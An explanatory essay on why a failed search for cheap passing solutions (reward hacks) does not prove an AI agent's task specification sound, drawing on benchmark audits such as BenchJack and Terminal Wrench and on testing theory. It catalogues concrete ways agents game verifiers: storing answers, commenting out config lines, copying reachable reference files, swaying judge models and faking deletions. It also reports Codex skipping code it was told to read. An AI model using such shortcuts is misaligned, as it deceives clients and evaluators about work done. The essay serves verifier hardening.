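# Why failing to find cheap solutions does not certify a task specification

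## Task specifications, shortcuts and probes

An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. It reads files, writes and runs code, checks the results and tries again until it reports that the work is done. Because nobody watches every step, the person who assigns the task, the client, has to write a task specification beforehand. It states what the agent must deliver and the criteria a person or program will use to accept it.

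A verifier is whatever applies the acceptance criteria. It is often a set of automated tests or a script that compares files, but it can also be a second model acting as judge or a person with a checklist. It can check only what it can observe, usually the finished delivery and perhaps a log of how it was produced, so a delivery can meet every criterion without doing what the client wanted. Such a delivery is a shortcut, or cheap passing solution. People who train language models call the pursuit of shortcuts reward hacking, because the verifier's approval earns the model a reward during training.

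A delivery is a shortcut when it violates the client's intent, even if the agent broke no rule. In November 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, similarly described an AI model as cheating on a test when its solution violates the evaluator's intent, even if the instructions did not forbid the solution and the model had no reason to know better.

A probe is a deliberate search for shortcuts, made before the client delegates the task, and the prober is the person or model that carries it out. If a probe finds a shortcut, the client can change the specification or the verifier to close it, which is known as hardening. If it finds none, the outcome is a null result. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) writes A(c) = 1 if the verifier accepts a delivery c, and T(c) = 1 if c is correct. A shortcut is then a delivery with A(c) = 1 and T(c) = 0. A prober tries a finite number of deliveries,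 and a null result means that none of them was a shortcut. It is at best indirect evidence about the deliveries nobody tried.

### The nightly sales report

Suppose a retailer runs a nightly job that turns the day's sales into a report. The job takes three hours, and the retailer asks an agent to make it finish in under ten minutes with the same output. The verifier tests the result on 30 sample days from the archive. For each day, it loads the sales into a copy of the system, runs whatever schedule of jobs the agent delivered, times the nightly job and compares the report with the archived one.

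Before handing the task over, the retailer asks a second model to look for a way to pass the verifier without speeding anything up. The model soon finds one. Because the agent can see the 30 sample days, a delivery could store the 30 finished reports and return the matching one for each test. It would pass in seconds but be useless for any other day. The retailer adds archived days that the agent never sees to the verifier and repeats the probe, and this time the model finds no shortcut.

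One remaining shortcut is to do the slow computation in the afternoon and have the night job only copy the finished file. The night job then takes seconds, and the report is correct on any day without sales after the afternoon run. All the test days, visible and hidden, meet this condition because they come from a stretch of the archive with no late sales. In live use there are late sales, and the report omits them without any error message. An agent might deliver this in good faith, because moving heavy work to an earlier hour is ordinary engineering. The second probe therefore found no shortcut, although the specification still allows this one.

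### Why a specification leaves things out

The retailer was not especially careless. The requirement that the report include all of the day's sales was too obvious to write down, and the old job met it simply by running late enough in the day.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, give a general account of such omissions. A client starts with an intent, I, which is a mental model of the system they want, including the alternatives they have rejected and why. The agent receives a prompt, P, which is a lossy projection of I that leaves out unstated requirements, constraints that everybody assumed, and options that the client ruled out without recording it. The agent then optimizes for P. Where the text leaves several plans open, the easiest plan that literally satisfies it may be one that the client would have rejected immediately. Their example is a request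 to maximize test coverage, meaning the share of a program's lines that its tests execute. An agent can satisfy this request with tests that execute the lines without checking the logic.

The paper's experiments don't test this argument (they concern detecting cheating in records of finished runs), but it explains why putting more effort into writing the specification has limited benefit. Part of a client's intent consists of reactions to proposals that nobody has made yet. The retailer would reject the afternoon job as soon as somebody described it, but would not think to forbid it before then.

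A verifier can also fail to check what the task text asks for. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) lists cases from an audit of agent tasks. In one, the task called for a change in how a service starts up. The agent added the required line to the configuration as a comment, which has no effect, but a text search for the line still succeeded. In another, a script meant to diagnose failing disks relied on the disks' names and ignored the diagnostic data. A third task asked for a working tool to clone disk images. The verifier checked that the copy existed and matched the original byte for byte, and both checks passed even though the agent had made no independent copy. In each case the text made the client's wish clear enough, but the verifier tested for a sign of honest work that a shortcut could also produce.

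Even an elaborate verifier only checks for a list of traces that a completed task should leave. Ivan Bercovich reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, a public collection of command-line tasks on which developers compare their agents. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) describes one of his own tasks, which asked the agent to install Windows XP inside a virtual machine. The verifier searched the virtual disk for the fingerprints of 12 Windows files, required a screenshot to match the login screen with at least 85% similarity, and looked for a picture that only a completed account setup leaves on the disk. It is hard to think of an easy way to pass all these checks without completing the installation, but one may still exist.

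A verifier has to accept correct work that looks different from what its author had in mind, so its criteria can be too strict. *Veritas* (2026), a system that generates verifiers, instructs its model to use in every check the weakest comparison that still separates right from wrong solutions, and to relax any check that a correct but differently written answer would fail. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes a generated verifier for a banking task that rejected all nine valid solutions it received because its list of permitted actions omitted a harmless read-only query. Bercovich regards every additional word in the instructions as a chance to introduce an ambiguity, or a detail that the tests then miss. His rule is that meeting the instructions should imply passing the tests, which protects an honest agent from unfair rejection. Protection against shortcuts requires the converse, that passing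 the tests implies having done the work. Probes test whether this converse holds.

### How people probe

The easiest probe to run submits a delivery that cannot be right. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for writers of agent tasks, requires two checks on every task. The verifier must reject the untouched starting state, submitted by an "agent" that does nothing, and it must accept the author's reference solution. An empty file or a constant answer serves the same purpose as the untouched state. These checks expose verifiers that always accept or always reject, and little else. *VerifierBench* also covers verifiers that accept only the reference solution, and catches them by submitting valid variants of it.

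In automatic mutation, a script takes a correct answer, damages it in a controlled way and submits the result. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), a first round showed that the verifier rejected conspicuous damage, so the next suite used subtler kinds: changing one value deep inside an otherwise intact structure, shifting all the numbers together, or submitting the correct output for a different hidden scenario. The verifier rejected all 28,808 invalid answers. The paper rightly limits its claim to no incorrect decisions "across this finite stress-test suite", since all the mutated answers were derived from correct ones by rules that somebody wrote down. Mutating a sales report would not produce the afternoon job, because that job's reports are correct on every test day.

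Fuzzing is the mass production of odd inputs, a method that software testers have long used to make programs fail. Ray applies it to verifiers in five stages:

1. Define seed tasks with known correct answers.
2. Generate wrong answers by category, for instance an answer that contradicts itself, a program that only handles the visible tests, or a request with the right fields and wrong values.
3. Run every answer through two verifiers, one with a deliberate bug and one stricter.
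4. Save a record of each decision.
5. Compute all error rates from the saved records.

An answer that the buggy verifier accepts and the strict one rejects is a candidate shortcut. The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong answers to arithmetic problems, 87% of the wrong tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to another program) and 56% of the wrong programs. Ray planted the bugs, so these figures don't measure how common such bugs are in practice, but they show that a short, plausible mistake can make a verifier accept a very large set of wrong answers. A search that drew from a fixed pool of templates and learned only whether its answer had passed found a shortcut within four attempts in all 100 trials on arithmetic and all 100 on tool calls.

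The strict verifiers accepted none of the wrong answers, but Ray cautions that this result covers only the generated cases, not all possible answers. In one of the paper's results on existing software, a widely available validator for structured data accepted 0 of 80 adversarial inputs, but only because it could not parse any of them. The fuzzer had never reached the part of the program that it was supposed to test. Ray reports the acceptance rate together with the share of inputs that the verifier could parse, and anyone who quotes a null result from fuzzing should do the same.

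Trivial answers, mutation and fuzzing all work from a list of ideas fixed in advance. If the client tells a model to pass without doing the work, the model can come up with its own ideas. Bercovich calls this the "please hack" version of a task: the agent gets the normal task plus an instruction to cheat, and reviewers read what it tried. He also suggests a milder variant, which is to put the names of the tests into the prompt and look for agents that suddenly do better than they should. Probing is blind if the prober can't see the verifier's source code, as may be the case for the delegated agent, and verifier-aware if it can.

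Verifier-aware probing doesn't require running an agent. A model or person can read the acceptance tests alongside the task text and look for what the tests fail to cover. A LessWrong post, *every benchmark is broken*, reports doing this with Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each task had already received an average of three hours of human review, and an adversarial agent had tried to cheat on it. The writer gave Claude Opus 4.5, a model released after the benchmark was built, the instructions, files, reference solution and tests for every task, and asked it to rate the test coverage from 1 to 5. Fifteen tasks scored 3 or lower. The writer checked these, dismissed two as false alarms and left three undecided for lack of expertise. The lowest score went to a task in which the agent must recover lost changes to a website from the project's version history. Finished copies of the files were in a folder the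 agent could reach, and the tests compared only file contents, so copying the files would have passed. The gap is theoretical, since the post reports no agent using it, but it remained after the human review and the adversarial agent's attempts.

### Who probes today, and what they find

Most published probing concerns benchmarks, the collections of tasks developers use to measure and compare models. A benchmark task is a task specification like any other, with a verifier attached, and thousands are open to inspection. Far less is on record about work that companies delegate privately.

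Terminal-Bench now probes tasks before admitting them. Bercovich automated the "please hack" run for every task that contributors submit. The same effort fed into *Terminal Wrench* (2026), which ran over 40,000 adversarial trials on 1,860 public tasks and found that more than 15% of the tasks could be hacked. For its third release, the Terminal-Bench team describes a review that tests each task with the reference solution, a leading agent working honestly and a "cheating agent", while domain experts check that the instructions match the verifier. The team also moved the verifier into a separate container so that the agent can't tamper with it. Review can also miss other kinds of defect. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, including over-detailed instructions and outdated dependencies as well as weak verifiers. Some shortcuts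 come from outside the task files. According to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, the loophole agents use most often is fetching a solution from the internet, so the team has a judge model read every passing run.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest audit so far of the machinery behind such benchmarks. It introduces BenchJack, a verifier-aware prober that drives a coding agent through three stages. BenchJack first maps how the benchmark computes a score and where the scoring interacts with anything the agent controls. It then scans for weaknesses, using conventional code-analysis tools and a taxonomy the researchers distilled from earlier incidents. Finally, it builds a working exploit and improves it until it passes as many tasks as possible. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only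 information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks from software engineering, web browsing, desktop use and other fields. On nine of them its exploits reached near-perfect scores without solving a single task. (The attack success rate here is the share of a benchmark's tasks that the exploit passes.) Altogether BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws in eight classes:

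- The agent and the evaluator share an environment.
- Reference answers lie within the agent's reach.
- The evaluator executes code or data that the agent controls.
- Text in a delivery can sway a judge model.
- Text matching is too loose.
- The scoring logic has gaps.
- The evaluator trusts output that the agent can influence.
- The agent has more permissions than the task requires.

The exploit results deserve more trust than the count of 219 flaws because the exploits ran and scored, so anyone can check them. BenchJack itself recorded the 219 flaws, which vary widely in severity, and some cannot be exploited on their own. The near-perfect scores also came mostly from a few design decisions that exposed every task at once, especially a shared environment and misplaced trust in output. An audit like this is very good at finding weaknesses in the evaluation setup around a specification. The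 gap in the sales report is different because the setup works as intended but the criteria themselves miss something.

A second coding agent patched each benchmark against the exploit that BenchJack had found, and the old exploit then almost always failed. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions afresh, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. On others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, new exploits worked about as often as before. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to design, because a patch can't restore the boundary between agent and evaluator when both run in the same process. They repeated attack and repair for three rounds on the four benchmarks with sounder designs. The success rate dropped below 10% on all four and to 0% on WebArena and OSWorld, which test web browsing and desktop use.

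The experiment showed that one prober, built on one coding agent, could no longer find an exploit in these two benchmarks after they were repaired in response to its earlier findings. This null result is fairly strong, given how easily the prober had succeeded before, but it does not establish that the benchmarks are "unhackable", as the paper describes them.

The clearest published advice outside benchmarks comes from Trail of Bits, a security company. *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how its engineers use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to hunt for bugs in widely used open-source software. The /goal command lets the agent work on its own until it meets a success condition. Before the run begins, the engineers have Codex draft the condition, red-team it by listing ways a future model might be lazy, and revise it. When they discover new shortcuts, they rule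 them out in the next version of the prompt. Codex repeatedly skipped parts of a codebase after being told to read all of it, so the company supplemented the prompt with a tool that records which lines the agent has read. The post gives no figures on how many shortcuts the red-teaming catches or misses, so it is evidence only that one firm uses the method and is satisfied with it.

When a bug hunt ends with "no bugs found", engineers at Trail of Bits treat that as an intermediate result and have the agent continue. This practice is also worth adopting.

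### A found shortcut and an empty search

A single shortcut, meaning an accepted delivery that does not do the job, refutes the claim the client wants to establish, that every delivery the verifier accepts does the job. It does not matter who found the shortcut, how long they looked or how many other attempts failed. Somebody still has to confirm that the verifier accepts the delivery and that the client would not, as the two false alarms in the Terminal-Bench 2.0 exercise show. BenchJack checks the first by running its exploits, and a client can usually check the second just by looking at the delivery.

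When a probe finds no shortcut, those circumstances do matter. The retailer's second probe would deserve more confidence if the prober had been ingenious and had searched for a week, and less if it had tried three variants of the stored answers and stopped. Neither search would be a certificate, which is an argument that covers every delivery the verifier would accept, including those nobody has tried.

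## What a certificate would require

### The two claims in symbols

Let C be the set of all deliveries that an agent could hand in, including those nobody has imagined. As before, A(c) = 1 if the verifier accepts delivery c, and T(c) = 1 if c does what the client wanted. The claim that a shortcut exists is then:

∃c ∈ C: A(c) = 1 and T(c) = 0

The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one". The claim that no shortcut exists is:

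∀c ∈ C: if A(c) = 1, then T(c) = 1

The symbol ∀ means "for every". Exactly one of the ∃ and ∀ claims is true of any given specification. A single delivery proves the ∃ claim, but a null result proves the ∀ claim only for the deliveries the prober tried, however many that was.

In the sales report, T contains a "for every" of its own. Leaving the time limit aside:

- A(c) = 1 means that c produces a correct report for every sample day.
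- T(c) = 1 means that c produces a correct report for every day of live use.

Proving that a shortcut exists requires a delivery that passes on all the sample days and one day on which its report is wrong. The afternoon job passes on the sample days but is wrong on any day with an evening sale, and the retailer can check this by running the job. Proving that no shortcut exists would require showing that every schedule of jobs that gets the sample days right also gets every other day right, so the proof would need a reason why the sample days represent the rest.

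### What software testers found out

Software testers faced this problem long before anyone delegated work to agents. They run a program on some inputs and want to know whether it is correct on all of them. A verifier can be treated as a program that takes deliveries as inputs and outputs "accept" or "reject". A probe tests it on deliveries it should reject.

*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) describes a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life, but its users still needed every one to be right, because they couldn't know beforehand which ones they would ask for. Similarly, the verifier may only ever judge one delivery from the agent, but the client doesn't know which one it will be.

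Dijkstra added that a sample can miss whole classes of critical cases, and concluded that people can use testing to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their absence". People usually quote this slogan without its context. In the *Notes*, it follows from an argument about mechanisms that the tester treats as a black box. Dijkstra's remedy was to look inside the program and reason from its structure. Verifier-aware probers also read the source code, but this only helps them choose better deliveries to try, unless they also make an argument that covers the deliveries they didn't try.

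What would a set of tests have to be like for a pass to count as proof? Goodenough and Gerhart answered this in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), with a theorem that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. The theorem concerns test criteria, which are rules for what counts as a thorough test, such as "run every line of the program at least once". Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey from 1997, give the two properties that a criterion needs:

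- It is reliable if all the test sets that satisfy it agree, so that the program passes either all of them or none.
- It is valid if, for every error in the program, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion can reveal it.

Suppose a criterion is both reliable and valid, and the program passes one test set that satisfies it. Validity implies that if the program contained an error, some test set satisfying the criterion would reveal it. Reliability implies that the program would then fail every such test set, including the one it passed. The program therefore contains no error.

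A rule for probing can have these properties too. Suppose the retailer's second probe followed the rule "a capable model searches for an hour". The probe missed the afternoon job, so the rule lacks one of the properties. If another hour-long search would have found the job, the rule is unreliable, and repeating the probe would help. If no hour-long search would find it, the rule is invalid, and repeating the probe would waste money. These are the only possibilities because, as Zhu and colleagues report, Weyuker and Ostrand showed that every criterion is either reliable or valid for any given program. The retailer can't tell from the null result which case applies, since it would see the same result in both.

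Goodenough and Gerhart's theorem is useful only to someone who can show that a criterion is reliable, and they gave examples of why even testing every path through a program is usually not enough. Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, then ruled out a general solution. He called a set of test data reliable for a program if it reveals an error whenever the program contains one, and proved that nobody can construct an effective strategy that produces such a set for every program. ("Effective" means that a computer could carry it out.)

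Every program has a reliable test set. If the program is faulty, one input on which it fails is enough, and if it is correct, any set will do. But no procedure can find such a set for every program. If one could, running the tests would show whether any given program is correct, and Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no procedure can decide this for all programs. For the sales report, a perfect probe would need only one delivery, the afternoon job, but a prober who knew which one to pick would not need to search.

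Howden's proof is about all programs at once, so testing might still succeed for a narrower class. Chow, in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, accepted that the general problem has no solution and dealt only with control structures describable by a finite list of states and the moves between them. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that finitely many tests can establish that two programs are equivalent, provided the tester can identify a finite set of programs that contains both. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the size of that set, so even a large set requires few tests on average. But the tester has to know that the program belongs to the set, and the client of an agent has no such set.

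### Assuming that wrong work is nearly right

Testers mostly fill this gap with the competent programmer hypothesis, the assumption that programmers write programs that are correct or close to correct. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) shows how much follows from it. Let P be the program and Φ the set of programs close to it. The hypothesis is that either P or some program in Φ is correct. The tester looks for test data D on which P always gives the right output and every program in Φ that isn't equivalent to P gives a different output from P at least once.

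If the tester finds such data, P is correct. If P were incorrect, some program Q in Φ would be correct, and Q would differ from P on some input in D. But P and Q both give the right output on that input, so they can't differ there. Finitely many tests are enough to prove a claim about all inputs here because the hypothesis limits the alternatives they have to eliminate.

The set Φ is usually far too large to check in full. Testers therefore work with mutants, copies of the program with one simple change, such as a swapped operator or a deleted statement, and check whether their tests detect the change. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) describes the coupling effect they rely on, in which tests that uncover simple errors are in many cases also good at uncovering much more complex ones.

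Budd and colleagues proved a strict version of the coupling effect for some very limited languages. One is the language of decision tables, which match combinations of yes/no conditions to actions. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, but two tests per table entry are enough to rule out every alternative table, as long as each rule has its own set of actions. Without this requirement, they found two tables that agreed on test data sufficient to eliminate all the mutants but disagreed on another input. They had no such theorem for real programming languages and turned to experiments.

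Later measurements support the coupling effect as a tendency. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) uses Just and colleagues' classification of 357 real faults. Of these, 262 were coupled to mutants, 32 would have needed stronger or new kinds of mutation, and 63 were not coupled to mutants at all.

Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, studied 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google. They counted a bug as coupled if the tests added with its fix caught some mutant that the earlier tests had missed. They found that 1,043 of the bugs, or 70%, were coupled. A developer who had seen such a mutant and written a test for it would have had a good chance of preventing the bug. They then inspected 50 of the uncoupled bugs by hand. Stronger or additional kinds of mutation would have helped with 27 of them. The other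 23 had no obvious corresponding mutation, for instance because the fault lay in a subtle but valid configuration change or in a higher-level specification. Petrović and colleagues conclude that mutation testing helps developers assess whether they have implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether it is the correct algorithm.

The afternoon job belongs with those 23 bugs. It is very close to correct, since the code is fine and the schedule only needs a later start time. A tester who mutated the schedule would discover that the verifier doesn't distinguish afternoon from night, but standard mutations change arithmetic, comparisons and statements instead.

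These figures also come from people who were trying to write correct programs. Their mistakes are not especially likely to be ones the tests miss. An agent that revises its work until the verifier accepts it repairs every error the tests catch, so any remaining errors are ones they miss. (This also happens, to a lesser degree, when an honest programmer debugs against the same tests.) An agent may also write a program that isn't even close to correct. Tests that catch every nearly correct program may still accept one that returns 30 stored reports instead of doing the nightly job faster.

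The "beat the system" trials run by Budd and colleagues come close to this situation. The subject was an expert who knew the mutation system well and knew exactly which errors a program contained. The expert tried to get the faulty program through anyway, by devising test data on which it gave correct outputs while all its mutants failed. Across 11 programs with 25 errors, 5 errors got past the system, though the researchers note that this is a worst case and that ordinary debugging might well have caught them. Three of the five were omissions: a missing path, a missing computation and a missing clause in a condition. Such errors are hard for any testing method to catch, because the tester has to guess at something that isn't in the program. The trials differ from delegation in that the expert adapted the tests to a fixed program, while an agent adapts the program to fixed tests. The experiment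 shows that a motivated expert could defeat a method that relies on the coupling effect, but it can't give a general rate, because most of the trials had only one subject.

Another linking assumption is Daniel Jackson's small scope hypothesis, that most flaws show up in some small case, so a complete search of the small cases will find most flaws. Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, designed Alloy, a language for describing software designs. Its tool checks a design in every case up to a size the user chooses. One evening sale is enough to expose the retailer's afternoon job, and a search through all possible days with at most two sales, at any hour, would include a day with an evening sale.

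The hypothesis depends on flaws being unrelated to the search limit. A delivery that stores the right answer for every case up to the limit passes the whole search and fails on anything larger. A programmer trying to solve the general problem is unlikely to write this by mistake, but an agent that works until the small cases pass might.

### Where a certificate is possible

Some specifications permit so few deliveries that a person can go through all of them. A newsletter post, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, likewise counters Dijkstra's slogan by pointing out that if a function takes finitely many inputs, testing them all proves it correct. This is practical only when the number is small, as the multiplier shows.

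The retailer could arrange this by giving the agent less freedom. Suppose the agent may only choose the hour at which the heavy computation starts and one of four memory sizes. There are then 96 possible deliveries. The retailer can run the verifier on all of them and read through the list of those it accepts, where a start at three in the afternoon would stand out. Once the retailer has approved or rejected every entry, an agent cannot find an accepted delivery that the retailer hasn't reviewed. The drawback is that the agent can no longer rewrite the job, which may have been the best solution.

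A larger set of deliveries requires proof. Dijkstra's *Notes* give a small example of a proof that covers cases nobody has tried. A program keeps two numbers, r and d, with 0 ≤ r < d. It halves d, and then, if d ≤ r, it subtracts d from r. The proof shows that 0 ≤ r < d still holds afterward. After the halving, 0 ≤ r < 2d. If r < d, the program does nothing more and the condition holds. If d ≤ r, subtracting d from r leaves a number that is at least 0 and less than d, so the condition holds again. The argument covers infinitely many pairs of numbers in two steps, and it requires the text of the program.

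People can also write such arguments in a formal language and have a program called a proof checker examine every step. Brucker (2016), in *Dijkstra's Aircraft*, mentions complete operating system kernels among the things that people have verified, although the cost of full verification often leads them to test instead. A client can make a machine-checked proof part of the delivery. Let F(c) = 1 if delivery c satisfies a formal statement of the task. If the verifier accepts a delivery only together with a valid proof of F(c) = 1, and the proof checker is sound and out of the agent's reach, then:

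∀c ∈ C: if A(c) = 1, then F(c) = 1

This is a certificate, but it is about F, and the client cares about T.

### Where proof stops

Part of the difference between F and T comes from assumptions about the world the program will run in. Dijkstra's small proof assumes exact arithmetic, which real computers don't always provide. He admitted to a mistake of his own in implementing the programming language ALGOL 60, where his group made the test "x = y" succeed even if the numbers differed in the last digit. a could then equal b and b equal c without a equaling c, so any proof that relied on ordinary equality no longer applied. He advised stating such assumptions openly as part of the proof.

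The greater difficulty is that F is a written statement, and a client can omit things from it as easily as from any other specification. The retailer might ask for a proof that each day's report includes every sale on record when the computation starts. An agent could prove this of the afternoon job, but the reports would still lack the evening's sales.

Vacuous satisfaction is a well-known example from model checking. A model checker is a program that explores every state a model of a system can reach and determines whether a given property holds throughout. Suppose an engineer checks the property "if a user sends a request, the system eventually answers it", but a mistake in the model prevents users from ever sending requests. The model checker correctly reports that the property holds, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition never occurs, but the check has not tested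 how the system handles requests. Engineers commonly guard against this by having the tool also produce a run in which a request occurs.

The same thing can happen even after someone remembers the late sales. Suppose the retailer adds a criterion that the report must include any evening sale. The sample days contain no evening sales, so the afternoon job meets the new criterion on every one. The requirement is now in writing, but the verifier has never tested it. Counting the sample days with evening sales would reveal this. The validator in Ray's experiments that could not parse its adversarial inputs produced a similarly empty result.

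The claim that no shortcut exists means that if the verifier accepts a delivery, that delivery is correct. A verifier that rejects everything satisfies this claim because it never accepts a wrong delivery. A certificate therefore has to include at least one delivery c that is both accepted and correct, with A(c) = 1 and T(c) = 1. This is one reason benchmark authors run their reference solution through the verifier.

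### When no verifier can tell the difference

For some tasks no certificate is possible, because any verifier that accepts honest work must also accept a shortcut. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a task from Terminal-Bench. The agent has to delete data securely, which means overwriting it several times so that nobody can recover it. An ordinary deletion only removes the file from view. The task runs in a container, an isolated software environment, which in this case has no access to the underlying file system. From inside the container, both kinds of deletion leave the same observable state.

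Let o(c) be everything the verifier can observe about delivery c. The verifier's decision A(c) depends only on o(c), so it must be the same for any two deliveries that look alike. Let h be the honest deletion and s the sham one, and suppose they look alike, so o(h) = o(s), but only h does the task, so T(h) = 1 and T(s) = 0. Then A(h) = A(s), so either the verifier accepts both and s is a shortcut, or it rejects both and no honest agent can pass.

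Better tests don't help here. Zhong and colleagues class the task as unfixable at the level of the verifier and conclude that fixing it would require redesigning the evaluation infrastructure. In terms of the argument above, o has to change. A verifier that could read the disk beneath the container, or a record of the agent's actions that the agent could not alter, might be able to tell the two deletions apart. So before a client pays for a probe, it is worth asking whether honest and sham work would leave different traces anywhere the verifier can look. If they wouldn't, a shortcut certainly exists, and a null result means only that the prober missed it.

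### Nobody asks for certainty

A practical client may find this irrelevant. The retailer wanted reasonable confidence at a reasonable price, not a theorem. Programmers have answered Dijkstra this way for decades, adding that proofs also rest on assumptions, so no method delivers certainty. They are right. Researchers drew the same lesson from Howden's result and, as Zhu and colleagues recount, largely gave up looking for ideal test criteria and settled for workable approximations.

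A client who gives up certainty still needs some idea of how much confidence a null result supports, and software testing has no ready way to calculate it. After two decades of research on test criteria, Zhu and colleagues wrote that the exact relationship between satisfying a criterion and the software's reliability remained unclear.

The confidence a client needs also depends on how many tasks it delegates. Dijkstra observed that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability about pᴺ. Similarly, if each of 100 delegated tasks independently has a 99% chance of coming back without a shortcut, the chance that all of them do is about 37%. A level of confidence that is enough for the retailer, with its single nightly job, may be far too low for a company that delegates hundreds of jobs a week. Both need to estimate the chance that a shortcut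 remains after the probe has found nothing, which depends on how likely the probe was to find one if one existed.

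## How much a null result should change belief

### From prior to posterior

Let π be the client's estimate, before the probe, of the chance that the specification allows at least one shortcut. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the probe finds a shortcut if one exists. Assume also that the probe never reports a shortcut where none exists, which is reasonable if somebody confirms each reported shortcut.

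A null result can then come about in two ways. Either a shortcut exists and the probe misses it, which has probability π(1−d), or no shortcut exists, which has probability 1−π. The chance that a shortcut exists after a null result is the probability of a miss divided by the sum of the two:

P(shortcut exists | null result) = π(1−d) / (π(1−d) + 1−π)

Suppose the retailer initially puts the probability that a shortcut exists at π = 0.5, and the prober finds none. The chance that one remains depends on d, the probability that the prober finds a shortcut if one exists. If d = 0.8, the probability that a shortcut exists and the prober misses it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the chance that one remains is 0.1/(0.5 + 0.1), or 17%. If d = 0.3, the probability of a miss rises to 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the chance that one remains is 0.35/(0.5 + 0.35), or 41%.

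The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the chance that a shortcut exists divided by the chance that none does. A null result multiplies the odds by 1−d. With d = 0.8, odds of 1 to 1 become 0.2 to 1, a probability of 17%, as before. The factor 1−d doesn't depend on π, so it measures the probe's contribution separately from the client's prior belief, π.

Clients can sometimes use a base rate for π. *Terminal Wrench* found shortcuts in more than 15% of public terminal tasks, so 15% is a sensible minimum for similar tasks. BenchJack could exploit nine of ten benchmarks, so a client whose agent shares an environment with the verifier might start at 90%. The table gives the chance that a shortcut remains after a null result.

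| Prior π | d = 0.3 | d = 0.8 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 11% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 86% | 64% | 8.3% |

A client who starts out 90% sure that a shortcut exists should still think one probably exists after a null result from a probe that catches four shortcuts in five.

### When absence of evidence counts

If a probe has any chance of finding a shortcut that exists, a null result is more likely when there is no shortcut than when there is one. The null result is then evidence of absence, though possibly very weak evidence. The formula shows that the popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is strictly true only if d = 0, when the probe has no chance of finding a shortcut. Bertrand Russell imagined such a case, a teapot orbiting the sun that is too small for any telescope to detect. Astronomers would see nothing whether or not the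 teapot existed, so failing to see it is not evidence either way.

Logic textbooks list the argument from ignorance, "nobody has shown that there is an X, so there is no X", among the fallacies. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that some versions of it are legitimate inductive reasoning and that the textbook examples are merely weak. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extend this into a theory in which the strength of such an argument depends on its content, not its form. "The prober found no shortcut, so there is none" has this form, and its strength depends on d.

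In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, the philosopher Matthew Brewer raises a difficulty for the view that absence of evidence counts only where scientists would strongly expect to find evidence. Researchers who study the distant past rarely have such expectations, yet they argue from absence all the time. Brewer thinks these arguments are warranted because they give researchers a framework for investigating auxiliary hypotheses, the further assumptions on which the main hypothesis depends.

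A null result from a weak probe can be useful because it gives the client a reason to check whether the prober understood the task, could run the verifier and had enough time. But a client who wants to delegate the task now needs a high d, the probability that the probe would find a cheap solution if one existed.

### Severe tests

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo treats this demand as a general requirement on evidence. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) says that data that agree with a claim are evidence for it only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have shown it to be false if it were false.

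A null result always agrees with the claim "this specification allows no shortcut". If the claim is false, the probe still returns a null result with probability 1−d, so the severity of the test is d. If d = 0.3, a specification with a shortcut would pass the probe 70% of the time, so passing is poor evidence that a specification has no shortcut. Mayo adds that a sincere attempt to find flaws is not sufficient, so the test isn't severe just because the retailer's second model may have searched as hard as it could.

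Severity leaves out the prior, which prevents the common mistake of crediting a probe with confidence the client already had. Suppose a client puts the chance of a shortcut at π = 5% and runs a probe with a d = 10% chance of finding one if it exists. A null result lowers the chance of a shortcut only from 5% to 4.5%. The specification is probably sound, but it is almost untested. Reporting only the 4.5% would hide how little the probe contributed.

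Mayo's article is mainly a criticism of Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two competing hypotheses. Among other objections, Mayo points out that the two hypotheses need not cover all the possibilities. Seeing one white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so overwhelmingly supports "90% of swans are white" relative to it, although one swan hardly tests the 90% figure. Similarly, if a prober almost always finds stored-answer shortcuts when they exist, its null result strongly favors "no shortcut" over "a stored-answer shortcut", but the afternoon job falls under neither hypothesis.

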